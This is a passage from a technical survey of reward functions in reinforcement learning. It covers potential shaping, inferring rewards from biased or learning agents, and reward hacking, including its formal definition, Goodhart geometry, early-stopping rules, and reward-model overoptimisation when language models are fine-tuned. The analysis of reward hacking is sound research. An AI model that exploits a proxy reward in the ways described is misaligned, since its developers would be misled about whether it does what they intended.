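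*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* shows that even the optimal value function can work poorly as a potential if the agent's starting estimates don't suit it. With this potential, optimal actions earn a shaped reward of zero and all others earn less. On a 25-by-25 grid, learners whose estimates all started at 1 or at −1 had not found a stable solution after 100,000 steps. At 1, every action turned out worse than estimated, so the agent had to try them all. At −1, even a poor action could look better than the untried ones. Starting at zero worked quickly but left the agent unable to tell optimal actions from untried ones, and starting slightly below zero solved this.

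Changing the starting estimates is hard when a neural network stores them, so the paper recommends shifting the potential instead. Suppose every step has a reward of −1, the discount factor is 0.9 and all estimates start at zero. A good step, which raises the potential from 2 to 3, earns −1 + 0.9 × 3 − 2 = −0.3. The agent's estimate for that step falls below zero, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat the step. Lowering the potential of every non-terminal state by 10 adds 1 to the reward for each step that doesn't end the episode. The good step now earns 0.7, while the reverse step, from 3 back to 2, still earns less than zero, at −1.2.

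The optimal policy stays the same because terminal states keep a potential of zero. But the shift adds 10 to the reward for every step that ends the episode, whether the agent reaches the goal or a pit. Early in training, the agent may therefore head for any terminal state it has found.

The effect of shaping on learning also depends on the algorithm. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, according to the returns that follow them. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves that potential shaping leaves the average update of these methods unchanged but can make individual updates noisier. For example, subtracting 1,000 from all three rewards in R1 doesn't change the average update but makes a typical update about a hundred times larger.

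If the potential changes while the agent learns, no single change to the agent's starting estimates can reproduce its effect. According to Bahrpeyma, it is unresolved how fast a potential can change without destabilising the learner.

### Limits that make behaviour more informative

If limited agents respond to differences that capable agents ignore, an observer might learn more from them. Two simulation studies tested this around 2020.

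In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a grid has a reward of 4 far from the agent and a reward of either 1 or 0 nearby. A rational agent goes for the 4 in either case. An agent that plans five steps ahead takes the nearby reward if it is 1, so an observer can tell from its route whether the nearby reward is 1 or 0.

Chan and colleagues simulated eight biases by altering the Bellman equation. Besides the illusion of control and optimism, these were Boltzmann choice, hyperbolic discounting, two forms of short-sightedness, a tendency to care only about the best moment of an experience, and a distorted view of gains and losses based on prospect theory. They generated 20 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions. Three of the states had rewards, each with four possible values, which made 64 candidate reward functions. An observer who knew the agent's bias watched it for up to 30 steps and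 used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each candidate.

Every bias except the one based on prospect theory had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than rational behaviour did. Optimism with ω = 3.16 was the most informative. But these were the best of the settings tested, and many others, especially the extreme ones, revealed less than rational behaviour did.

The same pattern appeared in a simulated driving task with four candidate rewards. Watching a driver who planned three steps ahead removed about half of the observer's uncertainty about the reward, while watching one who planned seven steps ahead removed almost none. The far-sighted drivers all merged between two other cars. The short-sighted drivers did too, except those who cared a lot about speed, who left the road to overtake.

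*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) studies agents that are still learning. In its simplest example, one action usually gives an apple and sometimes a banana, and another action does the reverse. If both fruits become equally likely whatever the agent does, an agent that has finished learning has no reason to prefer either action, so its choices don't show which fruit it likes. The two possible preferences then differ only by successor redistribution. An agent that is still learning does reveal its preference, because after getting an apple it tends to repeat its action if it likes apples and to switch if it prefers bananas.

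Giles and Chan also tested potential shaping on a random problem with 4 states and 3 actions. They shaped one reward in three ways, which gave four candidate rewards. A Boltzmann-rational agent that had finished learning behaved identically under all four, but a learner with β = 5 behaved differently enough across them that the observer became almost certain of the true reward over 500 episodes.

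The observer in this experiment knew that the learner's estimates started at zero. She could not have identified the potential without that knowledge because, by Wiewiora's argument, a learner with a shaped reward and initial estimates of zero behaves exactly like one with the original reward and initial estimates of Φ(s).

Watching an agent learn did not always help the observer identify its reward. On a grid with 25 candidate rewards, a learner revealed more than an experienced agent when both chose noisily (β = 2), but less when both chose less noisily (β = 10). In random problems with 3 to 6 states, a single episode from a learner revealed less than one from an experienced agent, but a sequence of 200 episodes revealed more. The experienced agent repeated nearly the same good behaviour, while the learner also reacted to worse outcomes.

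### When the observer has the wrong model

These gains depend on the observer knowing how the agent is limited. Suppose a far reward is 4 and a nearby one is either 1 or 4, with equal probability, and ignore discounting. A short-sighted agent sees only the nearby reward and takes it. An observer who assumes that the agent is far-sighted and Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 expects this choice 5% of the time if the nearby reward is 1, and 50% of the time if it is 4. If it is 1, the probability she gives to that value falls from 50% to 9% after one observation and to 1% after two, so more data makes her more confident in the wrong answer.

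Chan and colleagues found that an observer who treated a biased agent as merely noisy could end up further from the truth than if she had ignored its behaviour. In Giles and Chan's grid environment, the observer initially gave the true reward a probability of 4%, which barely rose if she mistook a learner for an experienced agent. Her inferences were worst in the first episodes, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse a task before researchers record their behaviour.

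The model doesn't have to be exact. Chan and colleagues' observer often did well if she knew the type of bias but not its strength, or recognised short-sightedness but modelled it wrongly. Giles and Chan varied a parameter that determines how much a learner relies on complete returns rather than on its own estimates. When the parameter's true value was 0.5, an observer who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%.

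Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small bias in the model of human behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward, if the bias is constructed for that purpose. They also prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so a more accurate model reliably helps. They tested this in control tasks with both human and simulated data.

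Evidence from people is harder to interpret than evidence from simulations, because nobody knows a person's true reward function. Chan and colleagues gave this as a reason for simulating their agents. An observer can at least check how well a model predicts behaviour. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tested this with a simulated driver whose attention was limited. It gave standard inverse reinforcement learning the driver's true reward and let it fit an additional reward, a discount rate and two kinds of random choice. Even the best fit was much noisier than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. In that case, adjusting the reward couldn't make up for a wrong model of attention.

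*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) instead builds limited planning into the model. It cites an experiment in which a mixture of strategies with different planning depths explained people's choices better than any single strategy. Its model therefore lets planning depth vary between situations, but assumes that a person has the same reward at every depth, with no potential shaping. Some such assumption is needed because, if the reward were shaped using the optimal value function as the potential, a person who looked one step ahead could behave exactly like one who planned without limit.

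## Optimisation that stops short, and reward hacking

An agent can plan far ahead and know how likely each outcome is, yet never reach an optimal policy because its developers stop the training early or deliberately limit it. If the proxy reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward, fully optimising the proxy gives the best possible result, but partially optimising it can give a worse result than not optimising it.

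### A proxy that does harm before it helps

Suppose the true reward for the options A, B and C is R1 = (10, 9, 0), but the agent optimises R2 = (10, 0, 9). A is the only optimal choice under both. The agent is Boltzmann-rational, and β measures how far the optimisation has gone. Training with a KL penalty of weight λ = 1/β gives the same choice probabilities if the reference policy picks each option with equal probability. The table shows the average true reward as β rises for R2 and, for comparison, two other proxies, R1 itself and R3 = (10, 1, 0).

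| β | Proxy R1 | Proxy R2 | Proxy R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.33 | 6.33 | 6.33 |
| 0.1 | 7.98 | 5.86 | 7.70 |
| 0.2 | 8.89 | 5.74 | 8.83 |
| 0.5 | 9.58 | 6.24 | 9.92 |
| 1 | 9.73 | 7.31 | 10.00 |
| No limit | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With R2 as the proxy, the average true reward falls from 6.33 to about 5.74 before rising, and it doesn't return to the level of random choice until β is about 0.54. The average proxy reward rises throughout, from 6.33 at β = 0 to 8.89 at β = 0.2 and 9.73 at β = 1.

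The harm occurs because the agent first learns that B earns nothing under the proxy. Between β = 0 and β = 0.2, the probability of B drops from 33% to 7%, which lowers expected true reward by 2.38. The probability of A rises from 33% to 51%, which adds back only 1.78. The rest of B's lost probability goes to C, which has no true reward. The agent clearly distinguishes between C's proxy reward of 9 and A's 10 only at higher β.

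For a single Boltzmann-rational choice, the slope of the true-reward curve at any β equals the covariance between the true reward and the proxy under the agent's current policy. When the agent chooses at random, the covariance between R1 and R2 is −6.8, so the curve falls at first. Once the agent rarely picks B, the covariance depends mainly on A and C, which both rewards rank in the same order, so it becomes positive.

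R3 also differs from the true reward, but it does no harm at any β. From β = 0.5 upward it gives better results than the true reward, because it makes B much less attractive and the agent settles on A sooner.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, show that as a proxy is optimised harder, the true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the third pattern "reward hacking" and the fourth, which R2 produces, "reward grokking". They study methods that draw several replies from a language model and use a proxy to choose among them, and R2 can cause the same fall in true reward there. If the reference policy picks A 10% of the time and B and C 45% each, a single draw has an average true reward of 5.05. Using R2 to choose the best of three draws lowers this to 3.53, and it takes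 seven draws to get back above 5.05.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimising a proxy could make the true reward worse. They call two rewards hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If there is no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable. An unhackable proxy may still miss distinctions that the true reward makes, as long as it never reverses one.

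The pair R1 and R2 is hackable because always choosing B scores higher than always choosing C under R1 and lower under R2. R1 and R3 rank the three options in the same order, but that pair is also hackable once the agent can choose at random, because B scores higher than a coin toss between A and C under one reward and lower under the other.

Simplifying the true reward can produce either an unhackable proxy or a hackable one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues consider a robot that chooses which rooms to clean among an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all of which its owner values equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom equally, and ignores the kitchen, is unhackable if the robot never chooses at random. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer the two clean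 rooms.

The first proxy also fails when policies can choose at random. A policy that cleans the attic half the time earns 0.5 under both rewards, while one that always cleans the kitchen earns 1 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy.

Their main theorem shows that this always happens. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they have the same policy ordering or one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same expected return. Only positive scaling, potential shaping and successor redistribution preserve the policy ordering, so any other non-trivial proxy is hackable, including most proxies with the right optimal policies.

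### Why nearly optimal policies don't escape the theorem

The theorem also holds for the set of all policies whose return is within ε of the best, however small ε is. It therefore applies even if we ignore disagreements about bad policies, which might not matter because a good learning algorithm should soon leave those policies behind.

In the three-option example, let b and c be the probabilities of picking B and C. The expected returns are

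J₁ = 10 − b − 10c

J₂ = 10 − 10b − c

A policy that picks B once in a thousand choices and A otherwise returns 9.999 under R1 and 9.99 under R2. A policy that picks C at the same rate instead of B returns 9.99 under R1 and 9.999 under R2. Both policies are within 0.01 of the best return under both rewards, but the first is better under R1 and the second is better under R2.

The same argument works in larger problems, because expected return is a linear function of a policy's visit counts, the discounted number of times it is expected to take each action in each state. If two linear functions don't increase fastest in the same direction, there is a direction that raises one and lowers the other from any starting point. A short step in that direction produces a hackable pair.

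The theorem therefore applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the set includes some policy along with every policy close enough to it. Examples include the set of nearly deterministic policies and the set of policies that give every action some positive probability, as standard language models do when they choose their next word.

Finite sets of policies are an exception, because one can gradually change the true reward until two policies with different returns tie, and stop before their order reverses. For example, changing R1 to (9.5, 9.5, 0) ties A with B. If the only policies are always A, always B and always C, this proxy is unhackable with respect to R1 even though it doesn't have the same ordering.

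*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this result, which fails if the policies' visit counts all lie on one line. For example, if the agent can only choose how often to pick A rather than C, any two non-trivial rewards rank the policies either in the same order or in exactly the reverse order.

The same paper proves the main theorem without requiring expected return to be linear, so the theorem extends to an agent that has the right reward but a wrong model of the transition dynamics. Unless the model is trivial or preserves the ordering of policies exactly, some pair of policies ranks one way under the model and the opposite way in reality. This applies to small errors in the transition probabilities, just as it does to small errors in the reward.

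### How much the disagreements can cost

Skalse, Howe and colleagues describe their own definition as strict, and arguably too strict. It doesn't account for how likely an algorithm is to encounter the two policies that the rewards rank differently, or in which order. It also treats both directions of disagreement alike, although behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward is usually harmless. They note that an agent is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Hackability therefore doesn't guarantee that hacking will occur.

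The definition also ignores the size of a disagreement. Skalse, Howe and colleagues suggest counting only pairs whose true returns differ by more than some ε. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a similar idea for errors in the dynamics, and counts a disagreement only if each side prefers its own choice by more than ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model misplaces at most a share δ of the probability for any action, no such disagreement exists when

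1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ)

With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.001, this rules out disagreements larger than about 0.1, out of a maximum return of 10.

For a proxy with the right optimal policies, we can limit the damage directly. Let the proxy loss and the true loss of a policy be the amounts by which it falls short of the best return under each reward. Every random policy has the same visit counts as some mixture of deterministic policies, so its two losses are weighted averages of theirs. It follows that

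true loss ≤ K × proxy loss

where K is the largest ratio of true loss to proxy loss among the deterministic policies that are not optimal. Always B loses 1 under R1 and 10 under R2, and always C loses 10 under R1 and 1 under R2, so K is 10 when R2 is the proxy. At β = 1, the agent has a proxy loss of 0.27 and a true loss of 2.69, almost exactly at the limit. With R3 as the proxy, K is 1, so the true loss is never larger than the proxy loss.

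The true loss must therefore shrink to zero as the proxy loss does. This would not be guaranteed if one of the proxy's optimal policies were suboptimal under the true reward, because that policy would have a true loss but no proxy loss. But K can be very large. If the proxy is (10, 0, 9.999), always picking C falls only 0.001 short of the best proxy return but loses all of the true reward. An engineer who saw only the proxy return would probably think training was complete.

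Skalse, Howe and colleagues conclude that developers must prevent hacking by restricting the possible policies or by controlling the optimisation, for example by limiting it. Limiting optimisation is sensible when a proxy has the wrong optimum, but with R2 the harm comes from light optimisation.

### The geometry of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for cases in which optimising a proxy first raises the true reward and later lowers it. The paper explains this by picturing policies as points in space.

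Each policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. The possible points fill a polytope, a shape with flat sides, whose corners are deterministic policies. For the choice between A, B and C, the polytope is a triangle with one option at each corner and the policy that chooses evenly at the centre. Each reward has a direction in which its expected return rises fastest, and the angle between two rewards' directions measures how much the rewards differ. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

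A steepest-ascent algorithm starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first it moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between proxy and true reward is less than 90 degrees, this also raises the true reward. Eventually the path reaches a face of the polytope, where some action's probability has fallen to zero and can't fall further. The path then continues along the face in the direction that raises the proxy fastest there. This new direction may be more than 90 degrees from the true reward's, in which case the true reward starts to fall.

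This happens, for example, when R1 is the true reward and the proxy is (9, 10, 0), two rewards that differ by an angle of only 10 degrees. The path starts at the centre of the triangle and moves away from C until it reaches the edge between A and B, where the agent picks A 47% of the time and B 53%. This raises the average true reward from 6.33 to 9.47. The path then turns towards B, and the true reward falls to 9.

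| Proxy | Angle to R1 | True reward at the start | Where the path turns | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 10, 0) | 10° | 6.33 | 9.47 | 9 |
| R3 = (10, 1, 0) | 50° | 6.33 | 9.91 | 10 |
| R2 = (10, 0, 9) | 110° | 6.33 | 5.26 | 10 |

R2 has the right optimum although its angle to R1 is more than 90 degrees. The path first leads away from B, towards a point where the agent picks A 53% of the time and C 47%, and the true reward falls to 5.26. In this case the turn helps, because the path then runs along the edge from C to A.

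In larger problems the path can turn many times, and the true return can fall on several stretches. But if the proxy has the same optimal policies as the true reward, the true return must rise on the last stretch, because that stretch is a straight line ending at a policy with the highest possible true return.

Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. Each turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall the longer optimisation continues.

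### When to stop

The geometry leads to a rule for stopping early. Suppose an engineer doesn't know the true reward but is confident that its angle to the proxy is at most θ, where θ is below 90 degrees. She should stop before the first step for which

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (the fastest possible rate of gain)

Proxy return rises fastest along the proxy's own direction. The rule works because a step φ degrees away from that direction raises proxy return at cos φ times the fastest rate, while some candidate for the true reward lies θ degrees from the proxy on the other side, and so φ + θ degrees from the step. The step lowers that candidate's return if φ + θ is more than 90 degrees, which is true exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ.

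With the proxy (9, 10, 0) and θ set to the true angle of 10 degrees, the rule allows the first stretch. The second stretch, towards B, gains proxy return at only 9% of the fastest rate, below the threshold of 18%, so the engineer stops at a true reward of 9.47 and avoids the fall to 9. With R3 and the correct angle, the rule allows the path to continue to A. With R2, the true angle is 110 degrees, so even the first step could lower the true reward, and it does. An engineer who refused to take that step would stay at 6.33 and miss the 10 that full optimisation achieves.

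Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the problem is on grids, grids with a cliff, random decision problems and tree-shaped ones. For each environment, they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and created a series of proxies by gradually mixing in the other. They optimised each proxy to different degrees, using a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy agent to approximate steepest ascent. In 19.3% of the 30,400 cases, the true reward ended below its earlier peak.

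A proxy with the right optimal policies can never show such a drop, because the true reward ends at its maximum, so the measure would miss the dip that R2 causes before then. The 19.3% also depends on how the rewards were drawn, so it isn't an estimate for carefully designed proxies.

The stopping rule prevented the drop in every case, but the average loss of true reward ranged from about 10% on the random problems to about 44% on the cliff grids. The median loss on the random problems was only about 0.1%, so a minority of cases accounts for most of the average loss there. The rule is cautious by design, since it stops as soon as any candidate reward would start to fall, even if most of the others would still rise. If the engineer underestimates the angle, the guarantee no longer holds.

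### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Even a proxy that ranks every option correctly can give poor results if training on it takes too long. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this for language models fine-tuned with a learned reward model. People usually judge such reward models by accuracy, the share of pairs of replies that the model ranks correctly. Razin and colleagues show that training speed depends instead on the variance of the reward over the language model's current replies.

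Their first theorem concerns policy-gradient methods. The time these methods need to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance under the initial policy)^(−1/3)

This holds whether one measures progress by the proxy or by the true reward. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. This is because each update compares the rewards of the replies the model is likely to give, and if those rewards are nearly equal, the update is very small. The proof also shows that the updates can't suddenly grow much larger during training.

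Suppose a reward model scores fluent replies between 0.99 and 1, scores gibberish −1, and ranks all replies correctly. A language model that already writes fluently almost never produces gibberish, so nearly all the rewards it receives are between 0.99 and 1. Rescaling the rewards to a standard range doesn't help separate the fluent replies, because the gap between them and gibberish still takes up most of the range.

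The second theorem compares two reward models for the same language model. One ranks every pair of replies correctly, but training with it can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by a given amount. The other ranks almost every pair wrongly, yet training with it achieves the same increase in a time at most inversely proportional to the initial probability of some good reply. This is possible because it gives one good reply a much higher reward than all the others. If there are 100 possible replies, and the reward model ranks the best one first and every other pair backwards, it ranks only 2% of pairs correctly. Training with it still leads the language model to give the best reply. Razin and colleagues prove this theorem for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each reply, and for exact rather than estimated updates.

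The three-option example shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose an agent of this simplified kind initially picks A 10% of the time, B 89% and C 1%, and that R1 is the true reward.

| Reward used for training | Pairs ranked correctly | Initial variance | Initial speed of rise in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 = (10, 9, 0) | 3 of 3 | 0.9 | 1 |
| R2 = (10, 0, 9) | 2 of 3 | 9.6 | 5.0 |
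| R3 = (10, 1, 0) | 3 of 3 | 7.3 | 4.9 |

The last column gives speeds relative to training on R1. Training on R1 is slow because the agent almost always picks A or B, whose rewards differ by only 1. Under R2 and R3 they differ by 10 and 9, so the true reward initially rises about five times as fast as when the agent trains on the true reward. R2 did harm when the agent started out choosing each option equally often, but it helps here because the agent starts out choosing B much more often than C. Razin and colleagues prove in a third theorem that which of two reward models works better for training can depend on the initial policy.

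Potential shaping can also speed up or slow down early learning, but not by changing the variance, which it leaves the same for a single decision.

### Tests on language models

Razin and colleagues tested these predictions on the language model Pythia-2.8B. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward because nobody can measure people's real preferences exactly. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of data, and made a sixth from ArmoRM by shrinking the differences between replies' rewards without changing the replies' order. They then put all the rewards on the same scale and fine-tuned the language model with each one.

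| Reward used for training | Variance under the initial policy | Accuracy on the model's own replies |
|---|---|---|
| Five learned proxies | 0.31 to 0.63 | 59% to 66% |
| ArmoRM with differences shrunk | 0.11 | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.26 | 100% |

The perfectly accurate proxy with shrunken differences raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of epochs, or passes through the training prompts, training on one of the learned proxies even beat training on ArmoRM directly. Across the proxies, the rise in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own replies, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow, so the negative figure doesn't mean accuracy is generally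 harmful.

Further tests used publicly available reward models with up to 8 billion parameters to train language models with up to 3 billion. The best reward model differed from one language model to another. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the highest variance, produced the largest rise in its own reward every time, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest rise in true reward. With longer training, true reward levelled off earlier under learned proxies than under ArmoRM, and sometimes fell.

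Variance matters only in gradual training. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the rewards, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

### Getting stuck on the second-best answer

Low variance across all likely replies can delay training, and so can a mediocre answer. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on the true reward can stall at such an answer. In one of its simulations, the best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. If the mediocre answer is much more likely than the best one at the start, the policy first moves almost entirely to the mediocre answer. Updates then become tiny, because the policy rarely tries anything else.

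A proxy that gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1 avoids this trap, and the policy moves directly towards the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is unlikely enough at the start. If p is its initial probability, training takes at least a constant times p^(−14/13) on the true reward, and at most another constant times 1/p on the proxy. The ratio of these bounds grows slowly, however, increasing tenfold only when p shrinks by a factor of 10¹³.

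Rewarding partial success can change what a model learns, even when the optimal policies stay the same. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the reply with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the reply followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. Following both instructions every time maximises either reward, so the two have the same optimal policies. When the model found one instruction much easier at the start, the reward with partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the two instructions were similarly hard, both rewards tended to work well.

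Partial credit can also work better than an all-or-nothing reward. In some runs with one easy and one hard instruction, the model learned both quickly with partial credit but failed with the all-or-nothing reward, which gives no guidance until the model happens to follow both instructions.

These findings make it hard to judge a reward model in advance. Shang and colleagues adjusted the usual accuracy measure to ignore mistakes about replies with a below-average proxy reward, which training tends to discourage anyway. The adjusted measure usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4.

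### When the proxy's best policy is wrong

In all these cases of slow training, the proxy's reward rises slowly or stalls along with the true reward. Reward hacking in the usual sense is different, because the optimisation succeeds and the proxy's favourite policy is a bad one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple example with three possible answers:

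| Answer | Initial probability | True acceptability | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy ranks the two common answers correctly, so optimising it helps at first. But it gives the highest reward to the third answer, which is the worst of the three. As the developer weakens the KL penalty, whose strength is λ, the average acceptability rises from 0.74 to a peak of 0.86 at λ ≈ 0.034, where the model has nearly stopped giving the second answer. If the developer weakens the penalty further, the third answer replaces the first, and the average acceptability falls to 0.78 at λ = 0.01, 0.55 at λ = 0.005 and 0.4 as λ approaches 0.

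Light optimisation is best in this example, unlike with R2, where the true reward fell at first and then rose to its maximum under complete optimisation.

Some definitions of hacking include only the case in which the proxy's optimum is bad. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses one by Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if its optimal policy has a lower true return than the reference policy, so a proxy with the right optimal policies is never hackable in this sense. The three-answer proxy is hackable because its optimal policy has an acceptability of 0.4, compared with 0.74 for the reference policy. The proxy (9, 10, 0) has the wrong optimum but isn't hackable, because always choosing B still has a true return of 9, which is more than choosing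 at random gives.

Experiments with language models have often found the pattern of the three-answer example. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, build on work by Gao and colleagues from 2023. In that work, the true reward at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and beyond some point it stalled or fell. Aouad and colleagues ask how this point depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. They find that the achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

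√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M. This doubles the divergence that is worth allowing, but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

They prove upper and lower bounds of this form in a model where each reply's true reward is an independent random draw. They also test the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explains 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

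*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concludes from a theoretical model that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, maximising even a proxy with little of this information can improve on the present situation.

A developer can't tell from a falling true reward alone which kind of proxy is responsible. Further optimisation raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward both with R2 at β = 0.1 and with the three-answer proxy at λ = 0.01, but she should continue in the first case and go back in the second. To tell the cases apart, she can find the options with the highest proxy reward and have people judge them directly. The top option under R2 is A, which is also the best by the true reward, while the top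 option under the three-answer proxy is the worst answer. This check is much harder for a language model, because the replies with the highest proxy reward may be ones that the model almost never produces before training.

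## Whether equivalent rewards differ in anything real

Two reward functions can be interchangeable in one environment and lead to opposite choices in another. Some differences between rewards may be just a choice of units, like metres and feet, while others may be differences in what an agent wants. Which kind a difference is depends on how we plan to use the reward and which tests we accept.

### A test for harmless ambiguity

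Skalse and colleagues treat a source of evidence as a function f that turns a reward R into data f(R), such as an agent's policy or a person's ranking of outcomes. A use of the reward is another function, g. For example, g(R) could be the optimal policies for R in some environment. The ambiguity left by the data is harmless for that use if, for every pair of rewards R and R',

f(R) = f(R') implies g(R) = g(R')

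Suppose an agent can either gamble or take a safe action that pays 1. Under the reward W, the gamble pays 4 for a win and 0 for a loss, and under L these payoffs are reversed. At even odds, the gamble has an expected reward of 2 under both, so gambling is optimal either way and an observer can't tell from the agent's choices which reward it has. This ambiguity is harmless if she only wants the optimal policy at even odds, but not if she wants it for a 0.9 chance of winning, when gambling is optimal only under W.

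Skalse and Abate point out that whenever the ambiguity is harmless, one can in principle compute the result from the data alone. For example, an observer who wants to reproduce an optimal agent's behaviour in the same environment can copy it without inferring a reward. Inferring a reward adds most when she wants to go beyond the data, such as by planning for a new environment, which is also when the ambiguity can do harm.

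Error-free choices can leave more harmful ambiguity about a person's reward function than noisy ones. Suppose a person always ranks a win above a safe outcome and the safe outcome above a loss. The rewards (4, 1, 0) and (1.5, 1, 0) both fit her ranking, but they disagree about whether she should give up the safe outcome for an even-odds gamble between the win and the loss. The gamble is worth 2 under the first and 0.75 under the second, while the safe outcome is worth 1 under both. If she instead chose like a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1, she would pick the win over the safe outcome 95% of the time under the first reward and 62% of the time under the second, so an observer could tell the two apart.

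The use g depends on more than the reward. Computing an optimal policy also requires transition probabilities and a discount factor, and predicting a noisy agent's behaviour requires an inverse temperature. Changing any of these changes g, so an ambiguity in the reward that was harmless before may no longer be.

### Which changes survive which conditions

The table applies this test to four kinds of change to a reward. In the columns for new dynamics and a new discount factor, "yes" means the reward change never alters the optimal policies. In the other columns, it means the reward change never alters the agent's behaviour in the original environment. In every column, "no" means it sometimes does.

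| Change to the reward | New dynamics | New discount factor | Noisy agent | Short planner | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Potential shaping | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Successor redistribution | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| General optimality-preserving change | No | No | No | No | No |

The noisy agent is Boltzmann-rational with a fixed β. The short-horizon planner knows the transition probabilities and takes the first action of the best plan for the next h steps. The learner uses Q-learning from fixed initial Q-values.

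Positive scaling multiplies every expected total by the same number c, whatever the dynamics, discount factor or planning depth, so the best policy or plan stays the best. A noisy agent responds to the size of the differences between these totals, so scaling has the same effect on it as multiplying β by c. Scaling also affects a learner, because its starting estimates don't scale with the rewards. Suppose a learner with a learning rate of 1 always takes the action with the highest estimate, starts with estimates of 15 for A, B and C, and happens to try B first. Under R1 = (10, 9, 0), its estimate for B falls to 9, so it tries the others and settles on A. Under doubled R1, its estimate for B rises to 18, so it keeps picking B for ever.

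With potential shaping, the intermediate potentials cancel along any trajectory, whatever the dynamics. Shaping also lowers all of a noisy agent's action values in a state by the same Φ(s), so the gaps between them stay the same. If the shaping was built for a discount factor of γ₁ and the agent uses γ₂, the agent receives a bonus of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s') each time it arrives in a state s'. A planner that looks only h steps ahead includes γʰΦ(s_h) in each plan's total, so it favours plans that end in high-potential states. A learner given the shaped reward behaves as if its initial value estimates were higher by Φ(s).

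The condition for successor redistribution depends on the odds but not on the discount factor, β or the planning depth, so of these only a change in the odds can violate it. But a learner responds to the rewards it receives, not to their average. Suppose a learner with a learning rate of 1 has already learned that the safe action gives a reward of 1. If it wins its first gamble, its estimate for gambling becomes 4 under W and 0 under L, so it gambles again under W and takes the safe action under L.

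The general optimality-preserving change includes the other three as special cases, so it can fail wherever any of them can. Each column has at least one "no" above the last row, so the last row is "no" in every column.

Some changes affect less than their row suggests. For example, if the agent acts forever, adding a constant to every reward is potential shaping, but it can affect only the learner, because at any discount factor it raises the totals of all policies equally, and likewise the totals of all h-step plans.

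### The zero and unit of a utility scale

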